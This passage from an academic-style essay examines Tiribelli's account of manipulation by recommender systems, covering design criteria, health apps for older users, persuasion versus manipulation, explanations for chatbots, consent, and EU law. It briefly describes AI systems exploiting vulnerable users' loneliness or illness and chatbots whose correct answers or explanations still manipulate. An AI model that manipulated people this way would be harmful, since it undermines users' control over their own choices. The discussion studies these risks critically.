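The studies that Mitchell and Douglas review bear more directly on targeting, and their results are mixed. Matz and colleagues showed in 2017 that Facebook "likes" can reveal a psychological profile and that adverts matched to it are more effective. Haenschen's 2023 study tested targeted Facebook adverts in the 2018 midterm elections in Texas. Across all the adverts, turnout was only 0.04 percentage points lower than in the control group, but adverts about abortion raised turnout among women in competitive congressional districts by 1.86 points. Tappin and colleagues, also in 2023, found that the benefits of targeting were very limited and depended heavily on context.

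These findings support a modest version of Tiribelli's premise, that a message matched to its audience sometimes leads a few people to act. They do not show that the message pushes people to act without thinking. A woman who voted after seeing an advert about abortion may have thought hard about the issue and fully endorsed her reason for voting, but the turnout figures would be the same if she had acted on impulse. The Texas result also comes from one topic and one group of voters, so it would need to be replicated before we could rely on it much.

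An average effect close to zero can still hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a platform shows gambling offers to 1,000 users, 20 of whom are as lonely as Paolo. If the offers lead five of those 20 to start betting, and nobody else, the average effect is only half a percentage point, but a quarter of the lonely users have started gambling. Tiribelli's examples mostly concern vulnerable people, so weak effects on ordinary voters neither refute nor confirm her claim. Confirming it would take studies of vulnerable users.

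There is some evidence that feeds can affect mood. Graff cites a 2014 study by Vogel and colleagues, who found that Facebook users tend to compare themselves with people who seem more popular or successful, and that this lowers their self-esteem. Later research has been less conclusive, possibly because people respond so differently.

Researchers can also study persuasion by having generative AI write the messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) did this in two preregistered online survey experiments on political persuasion. Surveys are better suited to measuring opinions than to showing what someone like Paolo does alone at midnight after weeks of offers. A closer test would send volunteers harmless offers, perhaps for a magazine, some at random times and some when they report feeling low. More clicks at the low moments would show that timing matters. If those volunteers were also less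 willing to stand by their choice the next day, that would be evidence of the loss of control Tiribelli describes.

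## Designing and regulating systems that do not manipulate

Experiments like that take time, and designers have to decide in the meantime what their systems may do. In her Italian article, Tiribelli proposes three criteria: intelligibility, heterogeneity and confidentiality of information. She wants engineers to build them in from the start, and public bodies and companies to use them when choosing which systems to adopt. She presents the criteria as a minimum that still needs conceptual and technical work.

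### Three criteria for designers

The intelligibility criterion requires a system to show each user, in language she can understand, how it has profiled her, which group it has placed her in, and which data and inferences it used. She must also be able to change those parameters or stop the system from using them. Tiribelli derives this criterion from explicability, a principle in the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Union in 2019. The heterogeneity criterion requires the filtered options to differ enough to offer real alternatives, and to bring the user into contact with different people as well as different content. Both criteria address the epistemological constraint, which is the limit that filtering places on the options a person can choose from.

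Confidentiality addresses the practical constraint, in which a recommendation bypasses reflection. It forbids systems from using sensitive knowledge about someone, such as an illness or a trauma, for goals set by third parties. Tiribelli doubts that anyone can now regulate what algorithms infer, because they process so much of daily life, but she thinks designers can still control how systems use the inferences. Designers would first train the system on human-labelled examples to recognise inferences that relate to health or trauma, even indirectly. The system would then show these inferences to the user, who could correct them, forbid their use or have them deleted.

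It is unclear what happens if the user does nothing. Tiribelli writes that systems should not exploit sensitive inferences for other people's goals, but her procedure protects these inferences only when the user asks. A woman recovering from anorexia may never open the settings page, so a ban by default fits the argument better. The recognition step also has a drawback. To protect the label "group of sad people", a system must register that it often indicates depression, which makes explicit a diagnosis that the label had left vague. The company would need to keep that result from the people who sell its adverts.

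Tiribelli cites Gobo, an experimental social media and news aggregator from MIT's Center for Civic Media, as evidence that designers can meet such criteria. Gobo told users how it had categorised them and by what rules, though she notes that its designers did not have her criteria in mind. The example suggests that such disclosure is technically possible, but a university experiment cannot show that a company dependent on clicks would accept it.

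### A health app for an older user

Suppose Samira, who is 72 and has high blood pressure, installs an app that recommends meals, exercise and bedtimes. She fasts during Ramadan and looks after her grandchildren every weekday afternoon. The app sets her the standard target of 10,000 steps and five meals a day that Tiribelli criticises in her 2023 health paper. It sends repeated reminders, with praise for users who comply and reproaches for those who don't. Tiribelli uses the term "motivation gap" for the mismatch between such advice and how a person can and wants to pursue her health. She reports that some older people ignore such recommendations or look for ways to fool the device. She warns that the technology, which is meant to keep older people active, may lead others to withdraw and become passive.

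An app that met the three criteria would tell Samira that it has classed her as inactive because her phone lies on the kitchen table while she runs after the children, and let her correct the mistake. It would offer her a swim, exercises at home or a walk with a neighbour after sunset, instead of five walking routes. If it inferred from her phone use at night that she was anxious, it could not use that inference to sell her a sponsor's sleeping pills.

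In 2024, Tiribelli and Calvaresi set out a fuller framework that divides autonomy into competency, authenticity and relatedness. Competency covers the mental and physical capacities a person needs to govern herself. The app should match its screens, language and consent form to what Samira can manage, without overwhelming her or boring her by oversimplifying. But people can reason competently about options that all reflect someone else's prejudices, and a test of competence can wrongly deny autonomy to people whose minds or bodies are failing.

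They therefore add authenticity, which requires that a person's options include what they find meaningful. The app would let Samira describe how she wants to live and would plan around her answers. Relatedness concerns the recognition and support people need from others. Samira could choose which relatives and friends the app involves, leave a group that makes her feel worse, and ask for psychological support.

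When recommendations clash with users' commitments, Tiribelli would have the app adjust whatever matters less to them, such as the step count or an eleven o'clock bedtime, so that it doesn't interfere with what matters more. The app could also introduce users to people who share their health goal and the values that shape how they pursue it. This might relieve isolation, but matching people by their values also works against heterogeneity. Tiribelli and Calvaresi warn that connecting people in similar conditions can produce closed circles and make bad feelings worse.

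### Persuasion and meaningful preferences

The two health papers seem to disagree about persuasion. In 2023, Tiribelli writes that health recommenders should inform and supplement a user's meaningful preferences, but should not reshape them to change her behaviour. A year later, Tiribelli and Calvaresi accept persuasion as a legitimate way to get people to give up unhealthy habits. These positions are compatible if the person does not value the habit. If a smoker wants to quit, an app that persuades her to resist her cravings serves a preference she already has.

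If Samira's doctor thinks fasting is dangerous with her medication, her health goals conflict with one of the commitments she values most. When a preference conflicts with a health goal, Tiribelli and Calvaresi want the system to offer a tailored explanation and educational advice, based on verifiable sources. This most plausibly means that the app may give Samira reasons to reconsider, but may not wear down her commitment with frightening pictures every night. This reading treats the 2023 rule as a limit on methods, although the rule's wording also seems to rule out the aim of changing her commitment.

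*Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications* (Calvaresi, Carli and colleagues, 2025), a later review that Tiribelli co-wrote, counts peer pressure and rearranged choices as persuasion, provided they fit the user's goals and the methods she has said she prefers. This makes the line harder to draw, because in 2023 Tiribelli had distanced her proposals from apps that motivate people through control and social pressure. The user's agreement to the methods might explain the difference. For example, Samira's sister could nag her about her tablets if Samira had asked her to and could tell her to stop.

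### Telling an app what matters most

The space for Samira's values could also expose her to manipulation. If she writes that she fasts, misses her late husband and lives for her grandchildren, a manipulator could use those details. To address this risk, Tiribelli and Calvaresi make the space a zone of confidentiality, so that nobody may use what she writes there to nudge or manipulate her for commercial gain. They also want providers to disclose any commercial interests their recommenders serve.

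This is a rule about use, so it depends on the provider being willing and able to follow it. It also needs to cover what others can infer from the app's behaviour. A month-long plan with no food between dawn and sunset suggests Samira's religion even if her own words stay private. Designers could reduce the risk by storing her answers on her phone and asking only for what the plan needs. For example, she would have to tell the app that she is busy on weekday afternoons, but not why.

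### What studies of persuasive health apps found

Nobody yet knows how well such software works. Calvaresi and colleagues searched five databases for research on persuasive health technology, collected 220 papers and kept 92, all published between 2010 and 2024. They used 16 questions to analyze the papers, covering topics from the technology and its users to legal and ethical problems. About 60% of the studies were purely conceptual, and only 13% involved more advanced prototypes or tested systems.

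Of the 92 studies, 36% reported attaining their goals and 56% attained them in part, while the rest made no clear assessment. The general aim of almost every study was to contribute to the design of a health application, so these figures don't measure how often persuasion succeeded. None of the studies focused on long-term effects, even though it takes a long time to see whether someone has changed a habit.

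Only three papers dealt with ethics at any length. In one, Rughiniş and co-authors examined apps for quitting smoking. Some apps offered coupons for electronic cigarettes without marking them as adverts, and some called smoking disgusting or stupid. Rughiniş and co-authors recommend that apps describe risks to "people like you" rather than to "you", because the apps lack detailed medical data on the individual.

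Another of the three, by Jacobs, discusses the calorie counter MyFitnessPal, whose rewards and comparisons with other users can worsen eating disorders. This gives some support to Tiribelli's example of the woman with anorexia, although the harm in that example came from advertisers rather than from a tool that many healthy users find helpful. Jacobs argues that vulnerable users need to consent to the app's goal, its persuasive methods, the kinds of messages it sends and the company's use of their data.

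### Can explanations protect people?

Many researchers hope that explanations will keep persuasion honest, but Calvaresi and colleagues found that users of health apps often disliked the explanations they got. Some users thought the explanations were too generic, some could not follow them, and some asked how the advice applied to their own case.

In *Beyond Technical Transparency*, a 2025 conference paper on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), Petrocchi, Tiribelli and colleagues argue that explanations should also tell users why a system is influencing them. They adopt Klenk's account of manipulation as influence that is careless about revealing reasons, so a chatbot's answer can be correct and still manipulative.

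Their remedy attaches up to four kinds of explanation to each answer. An informative explanation describes how the system interpreted the user's question, and a causal one traces what produced the answer. A precautionary explanation shows how uncertain the answer is, for instance by giving a confidence level of 85%. A justificatory one gives the rationale. For example, a tutoring program might explain that it won't solve an algebra problem outright because its purpose is to help the student work it out. To produce these explanations, the software would record information such as the model's confidence, the rules in force, the discarded alternatives and the user's profile.

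Petrocchi and colleagues admit that the system exerting the influence would also write the explanations, and that companies can use apparent openness to steer people. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes explanations that mislead by accident, through technical limits or human bias, from those in which somebody fabricates or conceals something. Petrocchi and colleagues have planned tests of their method but report no results. They intend to compare the decisions of people who get the explanations with those of people who don't, which would be informative. They will also ask people whether they trust the explanation, but people would trust a skilful deception too.

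If manipulation is defined by why a system chose a particular way of influencing the user, adding an explanation to its answer does not make the answer less manipulative, because the reason for the choice stays the same. A gambling site could choose offers because they attract lonely people and then describe this accurately. In user studies for *Explainable Persuasion for Persuasive Interfaces*, a thesis on online gambling, people accepted explanations of persuasive design, but their acceptance does not show that the explanations led them to bet less.

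Calvaresi and colleagues acknowledge that people can understand how a system arrives at its recommendations and remain just as open to its influence. Explanations may help someone who is mistaken about what is influencing her. Confidentiality would do more for Paolo, because it would stop the company from using his loneliness to time the offers.

### Consent in morals and in law

A person may have agreed to use the system that manipulates her. Gianluigi Maria Riva and Tiribelli distinguish inner endorsement from legal consent. They argue that AI algorithms can suspend inner endorsement and bypass the conditions that make consent valid. Under the GDPR, for example, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific and informed.

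Either can fail without the other. Samira might click "agree" on a form she cannot understand, which makes her consent doubtful in law even if the app only sends her sensible reminders. Or a lawyer might explain every clause to her, and the app might still show her a frightening advert that she acts on before thinking about it. Courts would find the advert harder to deal with, because English and Italian contract law largely ignores a party's motive for agreeing, which is where Tiribelli locates the damage.

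### The criteria and the AI Act

Tiribelli published her criteria two years before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Any comparison of her criteria with EU law is therefore a reconstruction, except for the criticisms she and her co-authors make in the 2025 review.

Article 5 of the Act, as adopted, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. Regulators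 can therefore often avoid the dispute over intention, though they may still have to address part of it because of the word "purposefully".

The Act's criterion of an impaired decision is close to Tiribelli's practical constraint, but she does not require significant harm. On her account, losing control of a choice is itself a loss, even if the choice turns out well. The Act's list of vulnerabilities is narrower than hers. It includes age, which covers Samira, but not grief, trauma or loneliness, so Paolo would have to argue that his loneliness counts as a specific social situation.

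In a review finished in December 2024, Calvaresi and colleagues object that the Act defines neither significant harm nor subliminal techniques, and that it gives no firm basis for telling manipulation from persuasion. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines address part of this objection. They describe lawful persuasion as transparent influence that leaves people able to judge the information for themselves, and they discuss physical, psychological and financial harm. But the guidelines are not binding, and transparency is a weak test if people can be manipulated even when they are informed.

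The review also treats AI in healthcare as high-risk from the outset, which is too broad. The Act's high-risk duties mainly cover AI in medical devices that need outside assessment and certain listed uses, such as emergency triage, so an app that recommends walks may not be subject to them.

### The criteria and the Digital Services Act

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act comes closer to the three criteria but applies to fewer systems. Its rules on interfaces, adverts and recommenders apply to online platforms, which are services that make their users' content public. They would probably not cover Samira's app unless it had something like a public forum.

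Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. This is not enough for intelligibility, because a general account of the ranking does not tell a user how the system has classified her. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. This lets people leave a personalized feed, but the alternative does not have to be more varied. The requirement closest to heterogeneity is that the largest platforms assess risks, including those to media pluralism.

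On confidentiality, the Act forbids platforms to show adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The ban does not cover ordinary recommendations, which can be used to exploit an illness just as well. It also depends on what counts as health data. Tiribelli fears that "group of sad people" would not count, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data revealing a sensitive trait indirectly can qualify for special protection. The ruling narrows the gap she describes but does not settle whether sadness is close enough to depression to qualify.

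The Act also bans "dark patterns", which are interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Calvaresi and colleagues welcome this but complain that the Act overlooks persuasion tailored to a person for her own benefit. The ban also has a large exception for practices that EU consumer and data protection law already covers.

In 2019, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes. Tiribelli's Italian article attributes it to the EU, but the Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation, and the declaration, unlike an EU regulation, is not legally binding. It still fits her argument because it encourages governments to consider protections that go beyond current ideas of data protection and privacy.
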